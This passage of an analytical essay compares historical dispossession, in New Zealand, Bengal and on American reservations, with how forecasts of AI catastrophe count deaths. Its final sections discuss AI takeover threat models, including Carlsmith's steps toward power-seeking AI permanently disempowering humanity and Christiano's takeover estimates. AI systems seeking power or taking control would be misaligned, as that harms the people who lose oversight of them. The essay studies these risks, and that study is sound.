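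In July the Waitangi Tribunal (2026) found that the decision breached the Treaty because the Cabinet had acted on a flawed rationale, without supporting evidence or meaningful discussion with Māori. It asked the government to pause, but the government brought three bills on Treaty references to Parliament in September, just before the election (Tukaki, 2026).

The November 2026 election left the coalition with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority (MacManus 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Two of its three parties, ACT and New Zealand First, want to abolish the Tribunal. Both also want to end the seven parliamentary seats reserved for voters on the Māori roll (Tahana 2026, *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders*). The coalition needs the support of a new centrist party, Opportunity, which insists on keeping the Tribunal. At the beginning of December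 the parties were still negotiating (Chapman 2026, *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*).

On the preliminary count, 36 members of the new Parliament, about 27%, are of Māori descent, according to *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament* (Rātana, 2026). Turnout in the Māori seats was 72.9%, the highest since 1996. But those 36 members belong to rival parties, and a majority of Parliament can repeal a Treaty clause or abolish the Tribunal even if most Māori voters object. Bayden Barber, who chairs the tribe Ngāti Kahungunu, told Rātana (2026), in *‘Another long three years’*, that Māori need to be in government but that their self-determination begins in their own communities and should not depend on the state.

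### The bargain before Plassey

Bengal was a much larger and richer society than New Zealand. In the mid-eighteenth century it was among the wealthiest regions in the world, according to a historian interviewed in *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, published by the University of California Humanities Research Institute (UCHRI). Its ruler, the nawab, was formally a governor for the Mughal emperor in Delhi but acted independently. The Company had traded from Calcutta since 1690, paying for Bengali cloth mostly with silver from abroad.

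In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj-ud-Daula, captured Calcutta after the Company strengthened its fort there without permission. Robert Clive retook the town early the next year with troops from Madras. By then Siraj had alienated several of his commanders and the Jagat Seths, the banking family that financed the government. They plotted to replace him with Mir Jafar, one of his generals, and needed a reliable army to do it.

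Clive offered one, at a price. In a secret treaty in June 1757, Mir Jafar promised the Company and the inhabitants of Calcutta 17.7 million rupees, comparable to a year's taxes from Bengal. He also promised the Company rights over land south of Calcutta and agreed to pay for its troops whenever he called on them. Clive and other officials also received large private gifts.

The two armies met at Plassey on 23 June. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, some 2,100 of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. But Mir Jafar and his allies commanded much of the nawab's army and held their men back. Siraj fled and was soon killed, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

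The plotters probably saw this as an ordinary coup. An earlier nawab had taken the throne by force in 1740 with the Jagat Seths' support, and bankers and generals had kept their influence afterwards. Mir Jafar still had an army and collected the taxes. He had some reason to think the Company would take its money and go back to buying cloth.

### From creditor to tax collector

Mir Jafar could not pay what he had promised, so he assigned the Company the taxes of several districts. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over three more districts to pay for its troops.

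Mir Qasim turned out to be a capable ruler. He paid off much of the debt, moved his capital further from Calcutta and trained an army on European lines. He then quarrelled with the Company's officials, who claimed exemption from internal customs duties for their private trade while Indian merchants had to pay. In 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed the officials' advantage. War followed, and the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne.

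Mir Qasim escaped and allied with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. At Buxar in October 1764, the Company defeated their much larger army with about 7,000 men, fewer than 1,000 of them European. The battle was hard-fought, unlike Plassey, and afterwards no other power nearby could drive the Company out.

In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return it promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. He had just lost a war and was hardly free to refuse, but he also benefited, because he no longer controlled Bengal and the Company was offering to pay him for the use of his name.

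The grant gave the Company an income that did not depend on trade. The Company used the taxes to pay the Indian soldiers who made collecting them possible, and spent what was left on Bengali cloth to sell in Europe, so Bengalis were now in effect paying for their own exports. It could keep expanding with few people of its own as long as local taxes paid for Indian recruits. Its armies across India grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indian.

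### The pensioned nawab and the Permanent Settlement

Bengal still had a nawab. Mir Jafar died early in 1765, and the Company recognised his son as successor only after the son agreed to give up most of his army and accept a deputy of the Company's choosing. After the Company acquired the diwani, it gave the nawab an allowance of 5.4 million rupees a year for his household, the police and the criminal courts. It had cut this to 1.6 million by 1772.

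For the first few years Indian officials still did most of the work of government, and one man, Muhammad Reza Khan, ran both the Company's tax collection and the nawab's administration. This suited the Company, which took the revenue without being formally responsible for order or justice. In 1772 it took direct charge of the taxes and moved the treasury to Calcutta. In 1790 it also took over the criminal courts, though the title "Nawab of Bengal" lasted until the 1880s.

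In 1793 Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, introduced the Permanent Settlement. Until then, Bengal's zamindars had collected taxes from villages and kept a share. The new law made them landowners, and each owed the government a permanently fixed sum every year. If a zamindar fell behind, the government auctioned the estate. Estates owing about two fifths of the revenue of Bengal and Bihar went to auction between 1794 and 1807.

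In Bengal, as in New Zealand, the law replaced several overlapping claims to the same land with a title that could be sold for debt. But most of the buyers in Bengal were Indian, many of them merchants, estate managers or officials. The Company wanted a dependable income and had no use for the land. Peasants stayed in their villages but lost much of their customary protection against higher rents. The new owners had good reason to support British rule.

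### The famine of 1769–70

The rains failed in 1769, four years after the Company gained control of the taxes, and famine followed. The Environment & Society Portal puts the deaths at up to ten million, a third of the population. That share goes back to Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772 and reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. But Bengal had no census for another hundred years, so nobody knew how many people a third was. The famine was, as History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* puts it, "massive but poorly documented", and the lowest scholarly estimates are a little over one million deaths.

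People in India and Bangladesh commonly blame the famine on the Company's greed. The best evidence for this is the tax record. Hastings told the Company's directors that collections in 1771 had exceeded those of 1768, despite the deaths, because officials had forcibly kept them at the old level. Survivors had to pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. Contemporaries also accused Company employees of buying up grain to resell at famine prices.

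Historians who put more weight on natural causes point to the drought, the difficulty of moving grain inland and the limited means of any eighteenth-century government. The UCHRI interview suggests that changes in Bengal's rivers and forests may also have contributed. In *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Hickel argues against the economic historian Tirthankar Roy that mass mortality under the British was not confined to southern India, and cites the Bengal famine as one of many in the north. These famines show a pattern, but we can't infer from them how many people would have died in Bengal in 1770 under an independent nawab.

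Drought started the famine, and the East India Company very probably made it deadlier by continuing to collect taxes. Even by the highest estimate of deaths, most of Bengal's people survived. A colony of rule needs living taxpayers, but the officials in Bengal were under pressure to send money that year, and many expected to be back in Britain before the deaths reduced revenue.

### Consent, reversibility and what remained

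Somebody with local standing agreed to most of the steps in both countries.

| Step | Who agreed | Why it could look reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Waitangi, 1840 | More than 500 chiefs, nearly all to the Māori text | Māori outnumbered settlers 40 to 1 |
| Crown purchases, mostly 1840–1865 | Chiefs who signed deeds, often over others' objections | Tribes still held most of the North Island |
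| Confiscation, from 1863 | None of those who lost land | The government promised some of it back |
| Land court sales, from 1865 | Individual owners, often in debt | Each sale was small |
| Treaty with Mir Jafar, 1757 | Mir Jafar, with the bankers' support | The nawab kept his army and most of his taxes |
| Grant of the diwani, 1765 | The emperor, after a defeat | The Company collected taxes in the emperor's name |
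| Permanent Settlement, 1793 | No body representing Bengal | It did not, since the terms were meant to last forever |

The people who agreed to a step were often not the ones who had to pay for it. Peasants paid for Mir Jafar's throne. When an owner sold a share in a block of Māori land, that owner got cash, and the rest of the hapū got another survey bill. So someone's consent to a step is weak evidence that the people as a whole accepted it, or would have if they had known what came next.

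In Bengal the loss became hard to undo within about two years. Mir Qasim still had an army and a treasury in 1763. By the end of 1765 the Company had defeated him and his allies, and Bengal's taxes were paying for the Company's army, which any later nawab would have had to defeat to regain power.

There was no comparable moment in New Zealand. Māori could probably have expelled the settlers in 1840, and the King movement still held a large territory in 1880. But the settlers outnumbered Māori from about 1858, and after heavy immigration in the 1870s Māori clearly could no longer have expelled them. Every resale also passed the land to a new owner who had broken no promise and could vote. By the time a government was willing to admit the wrong, returning most of the land would have meant evicting people who had bought it in good faith.

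Bengalis were always the great majority in Bengal, so when British rule ended in 1947, power passed to governments drawn from the local population, though Bengal was divided between India and Pakistan. Both parts abolished the zamindars' estates in the 1950s, about 160 years after Cornwallis had made them permanent. The Pakistani part became independent as Bangladesh in 1971. Māori kept their tribes, their language and about a twentieth of the land, and they depend on a mostly non-Māori electorate to honour the rest of the Crown's promises.

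### Why two cases cannot show what was typical

These two cases show that a people can lose control through purchases, debts and alliances as well as battles, and that some of those who lost it helped the process along. We can't infer from them how often this happened, and they were much easier to write about than a people that died out in a few years would have been. Both peoples were large and left plentiful records, and both have descendants who still argue about what their ancestors lost.

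Choosing the Moriori as the case from this region would give a different impression. They lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of New Zealand, and had a tradition of settling disputes without killing. In 1835 some 900 Māori from two tribes arrived on a European ship, armed with muskets, killed about 300 of the roughly 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive, 94% fewer than in 1835. In 1870 the Native Land Court awarded more than 97% of the islands' land to the invaders, on the ground that they had conquered it. Moriori descendants survive and reached a settlement with the Crown in 2021.

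## Studies of the survivors: language, income and health

Population counts and land records show who survived contact and what they kept, but very little about how they lived afterwards. Economists, linguists and psychologists have tried to measure that by comparing peoples who lost more with peoples who lost less. Hardly any of these studies include a group that lost nothing. Most of the income studies cover American reservations, where every people had already lost land and power. The results therefore show the harm of one further loss, and the total harm of dispossession could be much larger.

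### The slaughter of the bison

In the late 1860s several nations of the Great Plains signed treaties that gave the United States land in exchange for payments and an exclusive right to hunt bison. In 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a commercially viable way to make leather from bison hides. Hide hunters came to the Plains in large numbers, and American generals encouraged their troops to join in. By 1883 the wild herds were gone.

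In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains*, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023) compared nations that had depended on the bison with nations that never had. They used the heights of nearly 9,000 Native Americans, which the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team had recorded around the 1890s. Older people in the sample had grown up with bison and younger ones without. For each group of nations, they calculated the change in height between the generations, then compared the two changes. This cancels out any fixed difference between the nations, such as ancestry.

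Before the slaughter of the bison, people from the bison nations were among the tallest in the world, about 2.7 cm taller than other Native Americans. Those born after the herds were gone had no height advantage. In the 1900 census, mothers from bison nations who were born after the slaughter began had a child survival rate about 16 percentage points lower than mothers from other nations. Working-age men from bison nations were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation. Between 1945 and 2019, income per person was about 25% lower on the bison nations' reservations than on others, and the gap did not narrow.

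The height result is more convincing than the income result, although Boas could only measure people who were still alive. If the worst-fed children died first, the real effect was larger. Feir and colleagues put it between 2.0 and 3.5 cm, under one assumption about the children who died. There are no income figures from before the slaughter, so the income result only compares reservations with each other, and some other disadvantage of the Plains might explain part of the gap. Adjusting for land quality, the Dust Bowl, railways, wars and allotment made little difference to it. The estimates have changed between drafts. A 2019 version by Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, which compared the nations differently, gave a height loss of 5 to 9 cm and income gaps of 20% to 40%.

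It is surprising that the loss of one industry, however important, still lowered incomes more than a century later. Part of the explanation is that these peoples lacked control over where they lived and what work they did, so they could not adjust in the usual ways. They generally needed a federal agent's permission to leave the reservation, and officials supported little besides crop farming. Nations with better access to credit in 1870 later closed more of the gap. In the 2019 version, bison peoples who had also farmed before the slaughter had almost caught up by 2000.

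### Shared reservations and federal oversight

The government often put several previously self-governing bands on a single reservation. In the 1870s, for example, it concentrated several Apache bands at San Carlos in Arizona. Dippel (2014), in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development*, found that these reservations are 30% poorer today than others, even though the combined bands shared a language and culture. The gap remains among reservations of the same tribe.

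The main reason to doubt this result is that officials did not combine bands at random. They may have been more willing to combine bands that were already weak, or to give them worse land. To get around this, Dippel used historical mining rushes, which led the government to concentrate more bands on fewer reservations for reasons unrelated to the bands themselves. This works only if the rushes did not affect later incomes in some other way, and a nearby mining boom might well have done so.

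In a 2013 version of the study, the gap appeared in incomes from 2000 but not in those from 1990. This is probably because policy changes in the late 1980s gave tribal governments more to decide, which led to more conflict between the formerly separate bands over the following years. Returning power to a unit that the newcomers had drawn up evidently does not restore the governments that existed before.

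Other economists have studied the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, under which federal officials kept a large say in tribal government. Each tribe voted on whether to come under the act, and about two thirds did. According to the Hoover Institution's *Self-Governance Increased Long-Run Income Growth on American Indian Reservations* (2022), a summary of work by Dustin Frye and Dominic Parker, federal involvement in tribal projects from the 1930s through the 1970s was 42% higher on these tribes' reservations than on those that stayed out. By 2018, income per person was 12% to 16% lower on the reservations under the act, after allowing for incomes in the 1930s. Most of the gap opened before 1980, while the difference in oversight was large.

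The tribes chose which regime to live under, and those with better prospects may have been more likely to reject the Act. Frye and Parker therefore also looked at tribes where the vote was close, because a few families could have tipped it either way. This is a sensible check, but it leaves a small sample. Frye's earlier study of close votes, *The Indian Reorganization Act, Tribal Sovereignty, and Economic Development*, found that incomes under the Act were more than 40% lower in 1990. The later estimate is less than half as large, so the two studies are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

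More autonomy also brought more risk. Frye and Parker (2021), in *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations*, found that incomes varied more among the autonomous reservations, some of which did badly. *Courting Economic Development* compares reservations where Congress gave state courts authority over civil disputes in 1953 with reservations where tribal courts stayed in charge. The two groups had similar economies at the time, but the reservations under state courts, which had less autonomy, grew significantly faster. The paper attributes this to uncertainty over whether tribal courts would enforce contracts. The poorest reservations with tribal courts account for the average difference.

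So a people may sometimes earn more when outsiders hold part of its power. It may not be better off, though, because people also want self-government for its own sake, and many would accept a lower income to keep it.

### Languages that children no longer learn

A language can disappear without anyone dying early, if parents raise their children in another language and the last native speakers grow old. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) studied 6,511 languages, more than 90% of those spoken in the world, and classed 37% as threatened or worse. About 13% of that 37%, some 310 languages, had no first-language speakers left. Losses so far have been greatest in Australia, South America and the United States, all places where settlers took most of the land.

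The study tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, and five held up consistently. Languages were more endangered if they had few first-language speakers, if roads in the area were dense, if people in the country spent more years at school, and if neighbouring languages were endangered too. Surprisingly, languages that bordered on many others were less endangered. People who deal with neighbours every day often learn the neighbours' language and keep their own. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads do harm by connecting remote communities to towns, commerce and central government. Schools may do harm because most teach in the dominant language.

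These are correlations, and the best model explains only 34% of the variation. Data on schooling exist mainly as national averages, which may not reflect schooling for a minority in a remote district. The model also cannot account for past massacres or the punishment of children for speaking their own language, either of which could be the real reason a language has few speakers today. Still, the result about neighbours is evidence that contact alone does not destroy languages. The danger seems to come from contact with a society that also runs the schools and the economy.

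If only adults speak a language, researchers can use their ages to estimate when the last speaker will die. On this basis, at least 1,500 languages will have no first-language speakers by 2100 unless more children start to learn them. The estimate assumes that languages children learn today will stay safe, and that assumption probably makes it too low. The estimate would be too high if revival programmes spread, as they did for Māori from the 1980s.

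### Youth suicide in British Columbia

First Nations people in Canada die by suicide at about three times the rate of the general population, according to *Is Suicide a Water Justice Issue?*. In 1998 the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde published a study of how suicide risk varied among 196 bands, or local First Nations communities, in British Columbia. Coroners had recorded 97 suicides among the bands' 15- to 24-year-olds over five years, a yearly rate of 108 per 100,000, compared with 24 per 100,000 for all young people in the province.

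Chandler and Lalonde expected fewer suicides in communities that had kept or rebuilt a connection between their past and their future. No agency records that connection directly, so they chose six markers of it from government data.

| Marker | Yearly youth suicides per 100,000, bands with it | Bands without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early efforts to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
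| Most children in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Bands with none of the markers had a rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no suicides.

These rates are based on small numbers. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing bands, so a rate of 18.2 over five years comes to two deaths. At the rate found elsewhere, there would have been 13. That gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but a single cluster of deaths would have changed it considerably. The fact that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides is no evidence that those communities were protected, though readers have emphasized it. If 97 deaths fell at random on 196 bands of equal size, about 119 bands would have none.

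Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk* repeats the analysis with deaths from 1993 to 2000 and adds two markers, local control of child services and a majority of women on the band council. All eight markers were associated with lower suicide rates, and bands with all eight again had no youth suicides. The same communities tended to have high or low rates in both periods, which is better evidence of a real difference between communities than either period alone. Poverty hardly predicted suicide. But the same team did both studies in the same province, largely with the same bands.

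The bigger problem is that causation may run the other way. A community in crisis is in no position to negotiate self-government or run its own clinic, and governments may prefer to transfer services to communities that are already coping. The markers also overlap, since self-government never appeared without at least one of the others. *The RISC research project*, a study of injuries in the same province, describes the relationship as not causal.

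*Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* raises a different objection, that the markers may measure local autonomy as well as culture. This makes the study weak evidence about culture in the narrower sense, but the finding is, if anything, more relevant to what losing control does to people. Results from elsewhere are mixed. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* reports the unexpected result that young people whose parents thought they valued their cultural identity were no less likely to harm themselves.

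### Lemkin's idea of genocide

Raphael Lemkin, the Polish Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide", would have recognised most of these losses as part of it. He introduced the term in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944) to mean a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, with mass killing as one of several methods. Those foundations included the group's political institutions, culture, language, religion and economy, as well as the lives of its members. An oppressor first broke up the group's way of life and then imposed its own, either on the people who remained or on the land after removing them.

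United Nations officials kept much of this in a 1947 draft, which covered physical, biological and cultural genocide. Cultural genocide included banning a group's language and destroying its books and monuments. In October 1948 a committee of the General Assembly voted 25 to 16 to leave it out. Opponents thought the idea too vague, and some found it disproportionate to group the closing of libraries with the gas chambers. The majority included the United States, Canada, Australia and Brazil, which all had policies of assimilating Indigenous peoples.

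The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, and international courts have taken "destroy" to mean physical or biological destruction. Of the draft's provisions on cultural genocide, only the ban on forcibly transferring children to another group survived. In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the country's residential schools "cultural genocide", a term that has no standing in the convention.

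Lemkin's definition of genocide covers the destruction of a people as a society even when its members survive, which a count of deaths would miss. It requires a plan, however, and much dispossession happened without one. The Māori families who sold their shares to pay a surveyor lost their land through a law that served settlers' interests, but it would be hard to show that each buyer meant to destroy a people.

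### Plenty Coups and the end of a way of life

The Crow of Montana were one of the bison nations. Their chief Plenty Coups, who died in 1932, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman but would say little about the years after the bison disappeared. He explained that his people's hearts had fallen to the ground, and "after this nothing happened." In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what Plenty Coups could have meant, given that a great deal did happen to him afterwards.

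Lear answers that Crow life had been organised around hunting and war. A warrior who planted his coup-stick in the ground during a battle declared that he would not retreat past it. Once the government had ended fighting between tribes, a man on the reservation could still push the stick into the soil, but nothing he did with it could count as planting a coup-stick. The Crow no longer had occasions for courage as they understood it, and even cooking a meal had lost part of its point, which was to prepare someone for the next hunt or fight. On this account, the Crow had lost many of the things they valued and also their standards for judging whether a life was going well, and no study of height or income could detect the loss of those standards.

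Plenty Coups did not despair. As a boy he had dreamed that the bison vanished and a storm flattened every tree but one, the home of the chickadee, a bird known for listening and learning from others. The elders took the dream as advice on how to survive. Lear calls the resulting attitude "radical hope", a commitment to the idea that something good will come, held by people who do not yet have the concepts to describe it. He argues that this can be a form of courage rather than wishful thinking.

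Lear offers this as one possible reading of a remark that reached him through an interpreter and a white author. It describes well something a people can lose, but it isn't evidence that most Crow experienced their lives this way.

### Recovery, and the objection to counting only losses

Plenty Coups went on to farm, travelled repeatedly to Washington and helped defeat attempts to open the whole reservation to settlers. The education scholar Eve Tuck, who is Unangax̂ (Aleut), argued in *Suspending Damage* (2009) that communities learn to see themselves as broken when research documents only harm, even if the research is meant to win them compensation. The Anishinaabe writer Gerald Vizenor uses the word "survivance" for an active Indigenous presence that is more than survival. Chandler and Lalonde object to averages on similar grounds, because a single suicide rate for all First Nations does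 not describe any actual community.

There has also been a lot of recovery. *The Role of Cultural and Formal Institutions in American Indian Economic Development* (Jorgensen and Taylor, 2014) reports that reservation economies grew about three times as fast as the American economy in the 1990s. Equitable Growth's *Sovereignty and improved economic outcomes for American Indians* reports that real income per person almost doubled between 1990 and 2015, although large gaps with other Americans remain. The Hoover Institution (2023) found that the reservations where incomes rose fastest also had the largest increase in the use of Indigenous languages. *Mental health and cultural continuity among an urban Indigenous population in Toronto* found high rates of diagnosed mental disorders among Indigenous adults in the city, but many also reported good health and took part in ceremonies and other cultural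 practices.

These gains are a reason not to see survivors' lives as mostly damaged, but they are weak evidence that dispossession did little harm. Kalt (2022), an economist who has studied reservations for decades, told a federal commission that self-government since the late 1980s is the only policy that has ever improved conditions there. That is probably too strong, given the results on state courts and some tribes' casino income over the same years. But if it is even roughly right, much of the improvement came from restoring some of the self-government that tribes had lost.

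A community can revive a language that has no native speakers if there are descendants who want to learn it and records to learn from. About a third of the 1,500 languages that Bromham and colleagues expect to go out of use by 2100 have little or no documentation. Most of them still have fluent speakers, so linguists and communities have some decades to record them.

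## Death fractions and forecast questions: what they leave out

Many forecasts of catastrophe, including forecasts about AI, start from records of deaths. These records omit other losses, such as a language that children have stopped learning or a reservation that stays poor for a century.

### How to build a death fraction

Anyone who calculates a death fraction must decide what counts as one event, which population to divide by, how long the event may last and whose estimate of the deaths to use. Steinhardt took events from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. Of the 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, 17 killed at least 1% and lasted less than ten years.

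Eleven of those 17 happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. The published version of the analysis, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, puts the rate for events that kill 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. The 0.2% rate comes from a pattern in the data, in which events ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare. The list has no event that killed 10% of humanity after the Black Death. Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points over the same 25 years, so he does not treat the historical rate as a forecast.

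The Bengal famine of 1769–70 is on the list at 1.2% of humanity, which assumes 10 million deaths. On the lowest estimates, it killed only about 0.1% of humanity and would not make the list. Ten million deaths would be about a third of Bengal's population.

The ten-year limit matters most for the Americas. Mexico's two epidemics together killed about 3% of humanity, but over 29 years, so they are on the list only because Steinhardt counts them separately. By some estimates, contact had reduced the population of the Americas by more than 50 million by 1600, about a tenth of humanity. That loss would rank third, behind the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, if the list included events that last a century.

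Records of war involve similar choices. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) uses the Conflict Catalog, compiled by the political scientist Peter Brecke. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses the same catalogue. Our World in Data spreads each conflict's deaths evenly over its years, so a ten-year war with one terrible year appears as ten moderately bad years. Where Brecke found no death toll, Our World in Data assigns 32 deaths, the minimum for a conflict to enter the catalogue. Brecke also warns that the catalogue is incomplete, especially outside Europe. If raiders wiped out a people of 300 and nobody recorded the number, the data would either count 32 deaths or omit the massacre.

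### The Māori figures as a test

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in forecasting disasters. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* says the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the humans alive at the start of a five-year period. Would what happened to Māori after 1840 meet that standard, even if it were applied to the Māori population alone?

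The Māori population fell from roughly 80,000 in 1840 to 42,000 in 1896. That is an average loss of 1.1% a year, or 5.6% in five years, well short of 10%. The total fall of 38,000 was about 0.003% of humanity, which then numbered some 1.2 billion. Over the same years, Māori lost most of their land and became a small minority in a country that settlers governed.

The starting figure is uncertain. NZHistory calls the size of the Māori population in the first two thirds of the century unclear. The demographers Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, put it at 70,000 to 90,000 in 1840 and about 60,000 in 1858, while New Zealand Wars' *Māori Population Decline* gives 90,000 to 100,000 for 1840. The choice of starting figure and end date changes the answer:

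| Māori in 1840 | Average loss per five years, 1840–1896 | Average loss per five years, 1840–1858 |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 80,000 | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 90,000 | 6.6% | 10.7% |
| 100,000 | 7.5% | 13.2% |

So with a high starting figure, the first 18 years do pass the threshold. Averages also understate the losses in the worst years. Te Ara puts the fall in the Māori population between 1840 and 1860 at up to 30%, or 8.5% per five years if it was steady. It probably was not, since Pool and Kukutai describe the decrease in the 1850s as steep. On the extreme assumption that the whole 30% fall happened in that decade, the population shrank by 16% every five years.

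The end figure matters less. Riddell (2000), in *‘Improving’ the Māori*, reports that the 1896 census counted 39,854 people as Māori and another 5,762 as "half-castes". With a starting population of 80,000, the average five-year loss is 6.0% without the second group and 4.9% with it.

A fall in population also differs from a number of deaths. Pool and Kukutai estimate that 120,000 Māori died between 1810 and 1840, or 4,000 a year, of whom perhaps 700 a year died directly or indirectly because of war. Over five years, deaths at that overall rate equal more than a fifth of a population of about 90,000. But most of these deaths would have been expected at the pre-contact death rate. Life expectancy at birth had been about 30 years before contact, and in a stable population with that life expectancy, 3.3% of people die each year. The actual rate was about 4.4%, so the excess was roughly 1.1%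 a year, or 5–6% in five years.

The net population decline after 1840 could be larger or smaller than the number of excess deaths. Births replaced some of the people who died, which makes the decline smaller. But fertility also fell in the mid-nineteenth century because of miscarriages, malnutrition and sexually transmitted diseases, so part of the decline reflects children who were never born.

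Whether Māori suffered a catastrophe by the tournament's standard, applied to one people, therefore depends on figures that nobody knows well. This uncertainty does not affect the answer to the tournament's own question, which was about all of humanity. Even if there had been 100,000 Māori, the highest estimate, and all of them had died in a single day, the death fraction would have been 0.008%.

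### What the tournament asked

The tournament had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, and 80 were experts in various fields. They discussed their forecasts in teams from June to October 2022. Its second main threshold, for extinction, was a world population below 5,000. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

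| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | 0.38% | 3% |

For all causes together, the medians in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* were 9% and 1% among superforecasters, and 20% and 6% among experts. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since the participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even then, they depended heavily on expectations about AI progress. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. The experts went from 2% to 6%.

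Some of the teams argued from past death tolls. One held that killing nearly everyone would be so difficult logistically that extinction was very improbable, even on the broadest interpretation of the base rate. Others pointed to hard-to-reach people, including some two million in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. Another team compared such people to raccoons, arguing that an AI system would have no reason to exterminate them.

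These are reasonable arguments against extinction, partly because the threshold is so low. If there are 10,000 people in uncontacted tribes, the extinction question could resolve "no" even if everyone else on Earth died. But the arguments don't show that humans would keep control. Raccoons do well in many cities and have no influence over how humans run them. One team wrote that AI systems that took an interest in human affairs would probably want "to control and not destroy", because humans could be a resource. The team gave this as a reason for a lower forecast, which was valid because the question asked only about deaths.

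The pandemic forecasts show how a base rate can leave out the worst cases. Teams usually put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5% a year. The most common estimates, 0.3% to 0.35%, imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. The teams disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust the data. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, happened when a disease that already existed elsewhere reached people who had never been exposed to it, and that this could hardly happen again in a connected world.

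That adjustment is sensible for pandemics. Of the three epidemics on Steinhardt's list that began after 1500, two were in Mexico, so excluding the Americas leaves only the 1918 influenza. But a forecaster who applies the adjusted rate to AI has left out the cases in which people met something entirely new to them.

Neither threshold covers a future in which people survive under AI rule, and nor does the definition in the institute's 2023 project. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, one of the forecasters who use death rates as a starting point remarks that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) might be hard to classify.

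### Questions that join death and disempowerment

The AI Impacts surveys, which have polled thousands of machine-learning researchers, put the two outcomes into one question. In 2022 and 2023, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Will AI end everything*, a talk from 2023, uses the looser phrase "human extinction or the like". The median answer was 5% or, in a version that named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, 10%. The higher figure is odd, because an outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes together, but different people answered the two versions.

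Unlike the tournament's questions, a joint question counts disempowerment as well as extinction. But a researcher could answer 10% whether they thought nearly all of that risk was extinction or nearly all of it was survival under AI rule.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate went through control explicitly. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities for the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65%).
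2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of them seek power in ways that do great harm, say over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

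Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps gives about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to over 10% in 2022. No step specifies a number of deaths, but Hadshar's comparison table puts the product of the first four, about 14%, beside the tournament's forecasts of the chance that 10% of humanity dies. Hadshar notes that the definitions differ, but those four steps involve a trillion dollars of damage, which need not kill anyone.

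Lists of individual estimates have the same problem. In March 2023 SSC Podcast (2023), an audio version of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a series of figures for AI risk that ran from 2% to over 90%. Among them was 10–20% for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback. Christiano published a more detailed breakdown soon afterwards, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* put into charts. It separated takeover from death:

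| Outcome | Chance (2023) | Do most people die? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover in which most people die | 11% | Yes |
| AI takeover in which most people survive | 11% | No |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | No |

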